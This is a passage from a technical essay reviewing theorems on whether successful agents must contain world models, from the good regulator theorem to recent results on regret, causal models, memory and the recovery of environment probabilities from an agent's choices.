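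In the example, the labels were "low", "middle" and "high". If the four probabilities had been 0.1, 0.1, 0.55 and 0.8, the best guesses and bets would have been the same, so the same three labels would still have been optimal. Someone who saw only the label "high" couldn't tell whether it stood for 0.9 or 0.8. Recovering the posterior requires both M and the agent's strategy, which shows how the agent uses each label.

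Even the strategy reveals only as much as the tasks require. With the guess and the bet, the agent's choices show that "middle" stands for a probability between 0.5 and 0.75 and "high" for one above 0.75. Its choices would reveal the exact probabilities only if it responded optimally to bets with every possible break-even point. Wentworth's condition of a rich set of tasks is weaker, because it requires only enough tasks to distinguish the posteriors that can occur.

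*Natural Abstraction* still accepts that an agent able to serve any utility function must, as a whole, model the posterior. But the knowledge of what each label stands for could be built into the agent in advance instead of coming from the observation. In a neural network, the memory could be a pattern of activity that changes with each input, while the weights determine what the network does with it. The theorem would then apply to the activity and the weights together. This objection corrects what Wentworth says about M but doesn't affect the proof, which requires only the correspondence.

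### First proposals for applying it to networks

Wentworth's post doesn't work through a neural network example, but readers immediately proposed ways to apply the theorem to one. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, suggested treating the training data as X and the network's weights as M. Training stores information from the data in the weights, and the network later has to classify new pictures without access to that data. Shah concluded that the weights "can be thought of as a model of the world".

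The new pictures serve as Y. Without them, the network could just store the answers. Wentworth emphasised this point in a reply to a draft of the summary and suggested that S should be whatever the network has to predict. Wentworth also corrected a statement that every aspect of S must matter for performance. The condition is that every change in the posterior must change the optimal strategy. A fact about the system could affect how well every action turns out without affecting which action is best, and a regulator would then not need to remember it.

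This way of applying the theorem clearly satisfies the condition that information arrives in stages, but the condition on tasks is harder to satisfy. Suppose S is the correct rule for labelling pictures, and the training data leave the labels of two new pictures uncertain. Under one posterior, both are cats or both are dogs, with equal probability. Under another, each is independently a cat or a dog with equal probability. If the network labels one picture at a time, the best answer for each is the same under both posteriors, even if the network reports probabilities. Its weights would need to distinguish the two posteriors only if some task depended on both pictures together.

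Strict minimality also fails. Two training runs on the same data usually end with different weights if they start from different random weights. The weights therefore can't correspond one-to-one with a posterior that depends only on the data, though they may still contain that posterior.

Another commenter proposed looking for M inside the network, as a component that compresses early input and keeps it until later input arrives. The commenter expected a network to begin training with some small subnetworks that already make fairly good decisions, and training to strengthen these until they dominate. If the task requires combining earlier and later information, the successful subnetworks should include such a component. The commenter doubted that any real training set would be rich enough to make every difference between posteriors matter, so the component would store only the information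 that had mattered to performance so far in training. The commenter still thought this was enough to conclude that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use models of their environments.

Wentworth called these points "basically correct" but said that applying the theorem to any particular network would take careful setup. Someone would have to decide which parts of the network and its surroundings count as the system, the regulator, the memory, the two inputs and the outcome, and the right choice would vary by architecture. Wentworth expected that this could be done for most architectures in practical use, but had no plans to do it.

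The theorem's implications depend heavily on the network's architecture. A recurrent network processes its input step by step and carries forward a fixed number of values, which are a natural candidate for M. A transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, can usually draw on stored activity from every earlier word when it produces the next one. If M includes all that activity, the network may have access to all of X in some form. Containment is then easy to satisfy, and the architecture does little to force the network to summarise its input.

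Another commenter suggested using the theorem to locate M in an agent by comparing the agent's internal state at two times and finding the part that it keeps. But the theorem predicts what M contains only if the agent performs optimally on a rich set of tasks, so anyone using this procedure would also need evidence about the agent's performance. The commenter who proposed the compressing component assumed that training would lead to nearly optimal decisions. Neither that proposal nor Wentworth's proof establishes how much information about S a network must keep if its decisions are good but not optimal.

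## The view that near-optimal success on many goals is enough

Several theorems published since 2024 apply to agents that are good but not optimal. They require the agent to have small regret across a wide range of situations, meaning that it falls only slightly short of the best possible result. Each proof describes how an observer could calculate the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Like the theorem by Yamin and colleagues, these theorems show what an agent must contain but do not limit how much irrelevant information it can also hold.

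### Recovering causes from decisions

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to keep making good decisions when its environment changes. They describe the environment with a causal model, which consists of a diagram showing which variables directly affect others and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside, for example by fixing it at one value or flipping it between two. The agent knows which intervention has occurred and makes a single decision. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best decision.

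Suppose an agent makes the best decision under every such intervention and every random mixture of them. Richens and Everitt prove that an observer who knows the agent's utility function can then work out the causal model of all the variables that affect its utility, including variables the agent never sees.

For example, suppose a lamp is either on or off, and the agent gets 1 point for guessing which without seeing it. An observer wants to find out from these guesses whether a switch affects the lamp. The observer tells the agent that, with probability q, the switch will be down and the lamp left alone, and that otherwise the observer will force the lamp on. If the lamp is off 80% of the time when the switch is down, it is off with probability 0.8q overall. The best guess therefore changes from "on" to "off" when 0.8q passes one half, at q = 0.625. The observer can find this point by trying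 different values of q, and then recover the 80% figure by calculating 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If the same procedure with the switch up gives a change at q = 0.833, the lamp is off 60% of the time in that position, so the switch affects it. Once the observer knows how the lamp depends on the switch, they can study what affects the switch, and so on back through the diagram.

An agent with some regret may change its guess slightly too early or too late. If it always gives a definite guess and loses at most 0.05 points on average, it changes its guess between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the observer's estimate lies between 0.76 and 0.84. If it can lose 0.1 points, the estimate lies between 0.73 and 0.89. Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, the error in the estimate grows in proportion to it. As the error grows, weak causal links are the first to become undetectable. An observer with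 an error of 0.04 couldn't tell whether moving the switch changed the lamp's probability from 0.80 to 0.78.

They also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make decisions with small regret. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so making good decisions requires knowing how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

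The theorem requires the best decision to depend on the environment's probabilities, which excludes constant regulators such as Thobani's putter. Other exceptions require exact coincidences. For example, if a variable changes how widely another one varies without changing its average, it may have no effect on expected utility, and the agent's decisions then carry no information about it. An environment drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of containing such a coincidence.

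The result also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. Conant and Ashby's regulator satisfies this condition, since its action affects the outcome but not S, but most robots and control systems don't. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment, using an algorithm that queries optimal policies.

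Richens and Everitt describe their result as a "more precise, causal good regulator theorem". Conant and Ashby's regulator only has to do well under one set of probabilities, while Richens and Everitt's agent has to do well after any intervention on any relevant variable. A network may not be able to learn to do this from ordinary training data. If a disease causes a symptom, records of how often they occur together are usually just as compatible with the symptom causing the disease. A network trained only on such records has no basis for choosing between the two, so it can't be reliable under interventions on both. The theorem therefore implies that a network without a causal model will do badly after some interventions, not that training will produce such a model.

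### A bet on how often something happens

In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current one. The probability P of moving to a particular next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and does not change over time. The agent can eventually reach any state from any other.

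In Richens and colleagues' paper, a goal consists of conditions on what happens now, next or eventually. They write these conditions in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A goal may also include alternatives, as in one of their examples, where a robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This goal has a depth of three, meaning it has three successive subgoals.

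Regret, written δ, is now the largest shortfall allowed, as a fraction of the best possible chance of success. If the best agent could achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this bound for every goal up to some depth n.

Suppose an observer wants to know the probability P that a robot gets through a stiff door when it pushes. The observer gives the robot a goal that requires it to try the door ten times, returning to the door after each attempt. The robot succeeds if it beeps first and then gets through at most k times, or if it flashes a light first and then gets through more than k times. It therefore has to bet on one of these outcomes before it tries the door. The observer then repeats the test with different values of k.

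If P is 0.3, the chances are as follows.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better bet | Regret from the other bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most 3 | 46% |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 4 | 82% |

An optimal robot changes its bet at k = 3, and dividing 3 by the ten attempts gives the correct probability, 0.3. In general, an optimal robot changes its bet at the median number of successes, which is always close to P times the number of attempts. A robot with a regret of at most 10% must also change at k = 3, because a wrong bet on either side of that point would give it a much larger regret. If δ is 0.5, the robot could change at 2, 3 or 4, so the observer learns only that P is roughly between 0.2 and 0.4.

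The calculation works because the robot can always get back to the door and has no deadline, so the best possible chance of winning each bet depends only on P, k and the number of attempts, not on how hard it is to find the way back. Changing k serves the same purpose as changing the break-even point of the bets in Wentworth's setting.

### How accurate the recovered model is

For every transition, the observer's estimate differs from P by at most

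√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The first action is one subgoal and each attempt adds two more, so 50 attempts require a goal depth of 101. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 at that depth and about 0.02 at a depth of 1,001. At a depth of 2 it is 0.75, which is useless because a guess of 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5.

Greater depth can compensate for high regret. An agent with δ = 0.9 may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but at a depth of 1,001 its choices still determine P to within about 0.07. The actual error is also often smaller than the bound. For the robot at the door, with ten attempts and δ = 0.1, the bound allows an error of 0.15, but the robot's choices give the exact answer. Richens and colleagues prove that when regret is small and the goals are deep, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

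However, the goals need some depth. They prove that if all of an agent's goals concern only the next state, its choices may carry no information about the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead to the states it wants, but not how likely that is. If every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal, so the agent could behave the same way whatever the probabilities were.

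The recovered model also contains less information than a causal model. Suppose each state consists of two variables that change together at every step. The transition probabilities are enough for an agent to plan for any goal, but they usually don't determine which variable affects the other. An agent can therefore be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment without knowing what would happen if someone intervened on one of the variables.

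### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their approach in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead from a given state to at most 5 others. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. The agents estimated the transition probabilities from this experience and planned with the estimates. The recovery algorithm could observe only the agents' choices, and it used simpler goals than the proof does.

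For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, the error fell only from 0.171 to 0.155 over the same range. Deeper goals help an observer find out what an agent has learned, but they don't remove the error that comes from too little training.

All the agents violated the theorem's assumption because each had a regret of 1, the worst possible value, on some goals. The theorem's bound on the error is then infinite. But the agents' average regret was much lower, and the error still fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth they could handle at an average regret of 4%. The worst-case assumption may therefore be stronger than necessary, and theorems about average regret also suggest this.

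The size of the errors is harder to judge. Richens and colleagues describe them as averages over every combination of state, action and next state. The 20 probabilities for each state and action add up to 1, so estimating all of them as zero would give an average error of only 0.05. For agents trained on 3,000 steps or fewer, the errors were larger than this at every depth. If the averages cover only the transitions that can occur, estimating zero would give an error of at least 0.2, and the algorithm did better than that for all the agents.

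The experiment shows that an observer can recover the model an agent has learned from its behaviour, even when the agent sometimes fails completely. It can't show that good agents acquire models, because the researchers built these agents to learn a model and plan with it. Testing that claim would require agents that learned only a policy.

### Random choices

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent never chooses at random. Conant and Ashby meant the same thing by "simplest", so the theorem keeps their minimality assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumption for agents whose regret is below one half.

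The limit of one half comes from a robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k". If it then makes its attempts properly, it wins half the time whatever P is. The best possible chance of winning is at most 1, so the robot's regret is at most one half, although its choices reveal nothing about the door. If δ is less than one half, a robot must favour a bet that is much more likely to succeed than the other. The observer can then look for the value of k at which the robot's more probable first action changes.

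With m attempts, Cifuentes's bound on the error is

√( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, this is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that never randomises. It rises to 0.18 when δ is 0.4, and L goes to infinity as δ approaches one half. Cifuentes compares agents that randomise to randomised tests for prime numbers, which rely on less number theory than the best-known deterministic test. Randomness can replace some of an agent's knowledge of its environment, but the agent still needs some knowledge to keep its regret below one half.

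### Hidden states

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can't see which state they are in. The extension holds even in environments where every state looks the same, because the goals have no deadline. A blind robot that moves at random will eventually return to the door and push it as often as necessary, so it is as likely to win the bet as a robot that can see. The only useful thing it can know is P, which it needs for its first action.

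As Cifuentes points out, the robot can achieve such a goal without finding out that it has. The result depends on stating goals in terms of the environment's true states. If the goals concerned only what the robot observes, a robot to which every state looks the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probability. The theorem might also fail if the robot were penalized for taking too long, since moving at random would no longer be the best strategy.

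In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav instead look for a model of what the agent will observe. They assume that the environment repeatedly resets, which lets an observer recreate the same history and query the agent again. An agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must then encode a predictive model of its observations. If the observer recreates the history only approximately, this adds a small, bounded error.

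### Simpler goals

The bets in the 2025 proof are easy to describe in English but very long in the formal language, because it needs a separate sequence for every order in which the successes and failures could occur. For 50 attempts, a single goal contains 2⁵⁰ sequences, more than a quadrillion. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures.

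With the stiff door, the observer could ask the robot to bet either on getting through once or on failing t times in a row. If P is 0.3, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.34 and the chance of four is 0.24. An optimal robot therefore bets on failure when t is 3 and on success when t is 4. The observer can calculate from these two choices that P is between 0.276 and 0.318. Longer runs give narrower ranges, and the error falls in proportion to log n/n, faster than the 1/√n in the 2025 bound. Cifuentes proves that the same rate holds for agents with regret below one half.

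Unlike the longer goals, these can be almost impossible to achieve. With the longer goals, either "at most k" or "more than k" always has at least an even chance of success, so the best agent succeeds at least half the time. But if P is 0.5, a run of 50 successes and a run of 50 failures each have a probability of about one in a quadrillion. An agent trained by rewarding success would practically never receive a reward for achieving either. The theorem still requires the agent to make nearly the best choice between them, because regret is a fraction of the best possible chance. Accurate estimates from these goals therefore depend on the agent generalising from shorter runs.

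### What the agent and its environment must still be like

All the theorems about goals assume a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent can reach every state from every other. A single game of chess violates the last assumption because captured pieces never return, and so does a robot that can break beyond repair. In a very large environment, an agent might be able to return to exactly the same state 50 times but never do so in practice.

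The agent must also accept goals in the formal language and be competent at every goal that the proof uses. The experiment's small environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 attempts and a separate bet for each useful value of k, the original proof would require the agent to be competent at about 100,000 goals. Conclusions about only part of the environment require competence at fewer goals, because the proof treats each transition separately. For example, a robot that is good at all the bets about one door must have information about that door, even if it performs badly elsewhere.

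These goals are almost direct questions about probabilities. Cifuentes observes that, apart from the transition probability, the agent needs only enough arithmetic to compare its chances. Practical tasks are rarely like this. A delivery robot that finds a door stuck can push again or take another route, and it may do well by learning about doors as it goes. The proofs exclude such learning by requiring the agent to commit before its first attempt, so they apply to agents that already know how to achieve a wide range of goals. An agent that succeeds by exploring first may have much less information about its environment when it starts.

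## How much an agent must know when it has one goal or succeeds only on average

Richens and colleagues can recover a detailed model of an environment from an agent's choices, but only if the agent is competent at a very large set of specially designed goals. Most networks have a narrower purpose, and their designers tend to measure average success, which can hide complete failure on some tasks. An agent that succeeds only in this weaker sense must still know something, and in some cases we can calculate how much.

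### One bit of information for each bit of entropy

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), compare regulators that respond to the state of a system with blind regulators, whose actions are independent of it. In the notation of the good regulator theorem, their main result is

H(S) − H(Z) ≤ B + I(R;S).

The left side is the amount by which the regulator reduces entropy. B is the largest reduction that any blind regulator can achieve, starting from any distribution of states. Each bit of reduction beyond B requires at least one bit of information about the state.

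In the matching example, B is zero because always taking the same action only relabels one state's outcome as 0, which leaves the entropy unchanged for any distribution of states. Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't cover the regulator that matches 95% of the time. That regulator reduces the entropy by 1.61 bits, so its action must carry at least 1.61 bits of information about S.

The table compares the bound with the information the action carries if the regulator spreads its mistakes evenly over the actions that match other states. All figures except the success rate are in bits.

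| Success rate | Outcome entropy | Information the bound requires | Information carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 95% | 0.39 | 1.61 | 1.63 |
| 75% | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 0.21 |

The last column also gives the least information that any regulator with the same success rate could have. The bound is slightly lower because it ignores what the action reveals about the outcome. For example, someone who sees the regulator take action 3 knows that the outcome can't be 3. The difference is small when the regulator rarely misses. But a regulator that matches half the time has an outcome entropy of 2 bits, so the bound doesn't require it to have any information, although a blind regulator would match only a quarter of the time.

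The proof treats an informed regulator as a collection of blind ones. Consider only the occasions on which the regulator takes action 3. The states on those occasions have their own distribution, and a blind regulator that always took action 3 would do equally well on it. The entropy on those occasions therefore falls by at most B. Averaging over all the actions gives

H(Z|R) ≥ H(S|R) − B.

Learning the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Z) is at least H(Z|R). The entropy reduction H(S) − H(Z) is then at most H(S) − H(S|R) + B, which is I(R;S) + B.

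B has to cover every starting distribution because the states that lead to a particular action may be distributed very differently from S as a whole. Touchette and Lloyd didn't spell this out when they first published the bound, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), but it can change the value of B. Suppose a match gives outcome 1 instead of 0. Always taking action 2 then gives outcome 1 in both state 1 and state 2. This removes half a bit of entropy if all four states are equally likely, but a whole bit if only those two states occur, so B is 1. Every action gives outcome 1 in state 1, so a regulator can guarantee that outcome by matching in states 2, 3 and 4 and picking one of actions 2, 3 and 4 at random in state 1. If all four states are equally likely, this removes 2 bits of entropy with only 1.19 bits of information, which would violate the bound if B were one half.

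The same feature makes the bound hard to adapt to expected utility. If each match earns 1 point, a blind regulator can earn that point under a distribution in which the state is always 3. No informed regulator can do better, so a bound of the same form would never require information.

The bound is only a minimum, so a regulator may have much more information about the state than it uses. Touchette and Lloyd measure this waste with an efficiency, defined as the entropy reduction beyond blind control divided by I(R;S). In one of their examples, a controller tries to keep a quantity at zero by measuring it and subtracting the reading. If the quantity and the measurement noise follow bell curves of the same width, the reading carries half a bit of information about the quantity. Subtracting the whole reading wastes all of that information, because it replaces the original error with a measurement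 error of the same typical size. Subtracting half the reading has an efficiency of 1. Half the reading is the average of the posterior, so the efficient controller subtracts its best estimate of the quantity.

An efficiency of 1 is a form of minimality, since it means the controller uses all its information about the state. But the bound also holds for inefficient controllers. It concerns only information about the current state, not about what the actions do.

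### How much one optimal policy reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure information about what an agent's actions do. The environment has n states and m actions, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent sees the current state and always takes the same action in a given state. Its only goal is to maximize reward, which depends on the state. For instance, a robot might earn a point for every minute it spends in the kitchen.

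An observer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities then learns which policy is optimal. Harwood and colleagues represent the observer's initial ignorance by a uniform distribution over all possible sets of transition probabilities. They prove that the optimal policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. This is true for any reward function that doesn't give every state the same reward. It also doesn't matter whether the agent maximises its long-run average reward, its total over a fixed number of steps, or a total that gives less weight to later rewards. (If there is only one step, every state must have some chance of being the starting state.)

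With 10 states and 4 actions, this is 20 bits. Describing the environment's transition probabilities takes 360 numbers, because there are 40 state-action pairs, each with ten possible next states, and nine of those ten probabilities can vary independently, since all ten must add up to 1. Recording just one bit per number would take 360 bits, 18 times as many as the policy provides, and exact values would generally take infinitely many.

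The proof depends on showing that each of the 4¹⁰ possible policies, about a million, is optimal in an equal share of environments. For any two policies and any environment, we can swap the effects of the two chosen actions in every state where the policies differ. The second policy then has the same results in the altered environment as the first had in the original, so if the first was optimal before the swap, the second is optimal after it. The swap is reversible and preserves the volume of a set of environments, so the two policies are optimal in equally large sets. Harwood and colleagues also show that environments with ties between policies have zero total volume. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of 4¹⁰, or 2²⁰, which is 20 bits of information.

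In a smaller example, a robot moves between two rooms by pressing one of two buttons, and it gets a reward for being in the second room. Its optimal policy is to press whichever button is more likely to put it in the second room next. An observer of this policy learns which button is better in each room, which is 2 bits in total, but not whether that button works 90% of the time or 20%.

The robot doesn't need to know those percentages. In the larger environment, one agent could learn all 360 numbers and use them to plan, while another could store a table with one action for each state. If both were optimal, they would act identically, so their actions would reveal the same 20 bits. An optimal agent therefore contains at least 20 bits. A table of ten choices among four actions can hold no more than that, so every part of the table is relevant to the environment.

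This last point depends on the uniform distribution. The same proof works for any distribution that treats the actions alike, but for other distributions 20 bits is only an upper limit. A uniform distribution also virtually excludes unreachable states and actions with identical effects, both of which are common in practice. If a robot has several equally good routes, its designers can't learn much from which one it takes.

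Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal policies for future work. If an agent chooses correctly in at least nine of the ten states, its policy must still provide at least 15 bits, because the optimal policy is either the agent's own or one of 30 others that differ from it in one state, and distinguishing 31 possibilities takes just under 5 bits. But an agent can get nearly the best possible reward while making the wrong choice in many states, because the wrong choice barely reduces the reward when two actions are nearly as good as each other. A theorem about near-optimal agents has to account for how much each mistake reduces the reward.

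### How often an agent can bet wrongly

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, does this for agents whose average regret is low. The agent can choose at random, and it can fail completely on some tasks if it does well enough on others. Suppose it has two options with success probabilities u and v, and it chooses the worse one with probability w. Nayebi's first lemma is that its regret is

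δ = w × |u − v| / max(u, v).

The fraction is the regret from always choosing the worse option, so an agent that chooses it a third of the time has a third of that regret.

Nayebi applies this to bets on whether an event will happen. If the event has probability p, the two options succeed with probabilities p and 1 − p. The margin m is the distance between p and one half, and the formula becomes

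δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If one option succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%, the margin is 0.25 and the fraction is 2/3. An agent with a regret of 5% can then choose the wrong option at most 7.5% of the time. If the odds are 55 to 45, the limit rises to 27.5%. At 51 to 49, a regret of 5% sets no limit, because even an agent that always chose the wrong option would have a regret of only 4%.

The same calculation works for an average over many bets. If the average regret is 5%, the agent can bet wrongly at a margin of 0.25 or more in at most 7.5% of cases. Low average regret therefore requires an agent to get most of the clear cases right, but it implies very little about close ones.

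### Which histories the memory must separate

The memory theorem concerns agents that can't see the whole state and have to rely on their history of observations and actions. Suppose a robot faces a stiff door. In one history, it saw someone oil the hinges earlier, and the door will open with probability 0.75. In another, it didn't see this, and the probability is 0.25. The door looks the same in both cases, so the robot can tell them apart only by remembering what happened earlier.

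If the robot's memory is the same after both histories, its probability q of betting that the door will open must also be the same. It is then wrong with probability 1 − q after seeing the oil and with probability q otherwise. These add up to 1, so the robot is wrong half the time on average, whatever q is. Each wrong bet has a regret of 2/3, so the average regret is 1/3.

Nayebi's theorem extends this to a whole distribution of test cases, each consisting of a bet and a pair of histories that end in the same observation. For example, if the margins are at least 0.25 and a fraction f of the cases involve aliased histories that need opposite bets, the average regret is at least f/3. If an agent's average regret is 5%, at most 15% of the cases can therefore be of this kind. The proof doesn't assume that the agent is optimal or deterministic, or that its memory is minimal, so the theorem also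 holds for a robot that additionally remembers the colour of every door it has passed.

The 15% is a share of all the test cases, so the theorem is weaker when few of them require memory. If only a tenth of the cases involve histories that need opposite bets, the robot could alias them all and still have a regret below 5%. One of Nayebi's corollaries has the same limitation. It divides the tests into blocks, such as bets about doors and bets about lifts, and shows that the agent's memory must make the necessary distinctions within each block as regret approaches zero. But at a regret of 5%, it puts no limit on aliasing in a block that makes up a tenth of the tests. This matters for neural networks because training on an average loss does little to make them learn rare tasks.

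Another corollary applies when the right answer to the same question depends on a hidden condition that persists over time. An agent with low regret must keep track of that condition wherever it reverses the right choice in a clear bet. Nayebi compares the internal variables that track it to emotions, which influence many decisions at once, but makes no claim about whether the agent feels anything.

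### Why bets need several thresholds

In the fair bets described so far, the agent bets for or against an event, so it can choose optimally without distinguishing a probability of 0.6 from 0.9.

Having an agent bet on many different events doesn't always reveal the probabilities in its environment. Nayebi constructs a machine with a hidden setting that makes it display either an endless row of zeros or an endless row of ones. Zeros have probability 0.6 in one version and 0.9 in another. Because zeros are more likely in both versions, the best bet on any event is one that wins if the zeros appear. Optimal agents therefore place the same bets in both versions on every possible event, so their bets don't reveal which probability is correct.

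A threshold bet offers a choice between the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an optimal agent prefers an event with probability 0.6 to the first six, and an event with probability 0.9 to the first nine. An observer gets the probability by dividing the number of lotteries the agent turns down by ten. If the agent randomises, the observer replaces that number with the sum of the agent's probabilities of choosing the event. Bets with different break-even points work the same way in Wentworth's setting.

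With K evenly spaced thresholds and an average regret of δ, Nayebi proves that the average squared error of these estimates is at most

2δ + 1/(4K²).

For an optimal agent and ten thresholds, the typical error (the square root of this average) is at most 0.05. With a single threshold at one half, equivalent to a fair bet, the limit is 0.5, which is useless. With ten thresholds, the limit rises to 0.15 when the average regret is 1% and to 0.32 when it is 5%. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing one half would give a typical error of only 0.29. A regret of 5% can therefore be low enough to show that an agent distinguishes many of its histories, but too high to guarantee useful probability estimates.

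### When constant policies succeed

Nayebi also adapts the theorem by Richens and colleagues to average regret, using the same bets on whether a transition will happen at most k times in n attempts. With a margin of 0.25, the average error of the observer's estimates is at most about

1.73/√n + 1.5δ,

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. More attempts reduce the first part but not the second. In the version that limits the worst-case regret, deeper goals could make up for high regret. Here they can't, because an agent with low average regret may know nothing at all about a few of the transitions.

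Nayebi uses the theorem to explain why constant regulators can satisfy Conant and Ashby's theorem. When the agent has only one attempt, its bets show at most whether a transition's probability is above or below one half. Nayebi argues that a constant policy can be good enough for such short goals but fails when a goal requires coordination over many steps.

The length of the goals can't be the whole explanation. The matching example has only one step, yet a regulator needs 2 bits about the state to match every time. Some constant policies also do well on the deep goals in Nayebi's theorem. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of moving to each next state average 0.05. An agent that always bets on "at most k" is therefore right for about 95% of the values of k if there are many attempts. It can then move at random until it has made all the attempts, so its average regret is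 about 5%, although it knows none of the probabilities. The observer recovers a model that gives every transition a probability of zero, but the theorem still holds because the model's average error of 0.05 is within the bound.

Nayebi's other explanation, that the tests may be lopsided, fits this case better. If 95% of a set of bets favour "yes" with probability 0.75 and the rest favour "no" with the same probability, an agent that always answers "yes" has an average regret of 3.3%. To make the results about memory and partial observation informative, Nayebi requires a minimum share of tests with a clear "yes" and a minimum share with a clear "no". Before inferring anything from a trained network's low average loss, it would also be useful to check how well the best constant answer would do on the same data.

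### Where minimality returns

Nayebi needs minimality for a different conclusion, that two successful agents must have the same memory apart from how its states are labelled. Each history has a list giving the correct answer to every test as "yes", "no" or "too close to call", with a chosen margin defining "too close". Nayebi calls a memory minimal if any two histories with the same list leave the agent in the same memory state. The corollary also assumes that whenever two lists differ, the tests include a bet on which one history clearly requires "yes" and the other clearly requires "no". If two agents have minimal memories and their regret approaches zero, each agent's memory states must correspond one-to-one with the lists, and therefore with the other agent's memory states.

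The robot at the stiff door shows that low regret doesn't guarantee that two agents' memories are relabelled copies of each other. Suppose one robot remembers only whether it saw someone oil the hinges, and another also remembers the colour of the previous door. Both can bet perfectly, the memory theorem applies to both, and their memories agree on what matters for the bets. Ignoring the colour turns the second robot's memory into the first's, but the colour can't be recovered from the first robot's memory.

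Minimality in this sense also removes some relevant detail. If the door opens with probability 0.8 after one history and 0.9 after another, and no other test separates the two, a minimal memory has to merge them. Wentworth's minimal memory would keep them separate because his richer set of tasks includes one on which the best actions differ. Nayebi suggests that the corollary could help explain why different networks often develop similar internal representations, but the corollary assumes that each agent has discarded every unnecessary distinction, which reducing regret to zero doesn't by itself require.

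## The view that a model can be read into any successful agent

Artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in software and hardware, has produced many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. The best known include Valentino Braitenberg's vehicles, whose sensors drive their motors directly. A vehicle turns towards or away from a lamp depending on its wiring, and it stores no map of the room. Virgo and colleagues take such agents as a sign that Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't easily extend beyond its original setup. They still prove that every good regulator has a model, but they redefine having a model to mean that an observer can interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment.

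### Staying within bounds

The theorem concerns an agent and a system that interact deterministically in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent's memory state M determines its action. The system then moves to a new state that depends on its old state S and the action, and gives the agent an observation. The agent's next memory state depends on M and the observation.

An observer chooses a good set, the combinations of M and S that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if, from at least one starting combination, it and the system stay in the good set forever. To show this, the observer must find a regulating set, a non-empty part of the good set that the agent and system never leave once inside. Since the good set can depend on the agent's own state, the definition covers an animal regulating its body temperature as well as a thermostat regulating a room's.

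Virgo and colleagues mention a thermostat that keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat stores only whether the heater is on. Its sensor reports "cold" at 20°C or below and "hot" at 24°C or above, and the thermostat switches the heater on at "cold" and off at "hot". The room then cycles between 20°C and 24°C. The combinations of room temperature and heater state in this cycle form one regulating set. A larger one contains every combination from which the thermostat keeps the room between 19°C and 25°C.

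| Heater | Temperatures in the cycle | All temperatures from which the thermostat succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| On | 20 to 23 | 19 to 24 |
| Off | 21 to 24 | 20 to 25 |

### Turning the regulating set into beliefs

An interpretation map assigns a belief to each of the agent's memory states. Here a belief is a set of system states that the agent supposedly considers possible, with no probabilities attached. Virgo and colleagues read the map directly from the regulating set:

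ψ(m) = all states s for which the combination (m, s) is in the regulating set.

If the observer chooses the cycle, the thermostat "believes" that the room is between 20°C and 23°C when the heater is on, and between 21°C and 24°C when it is off.

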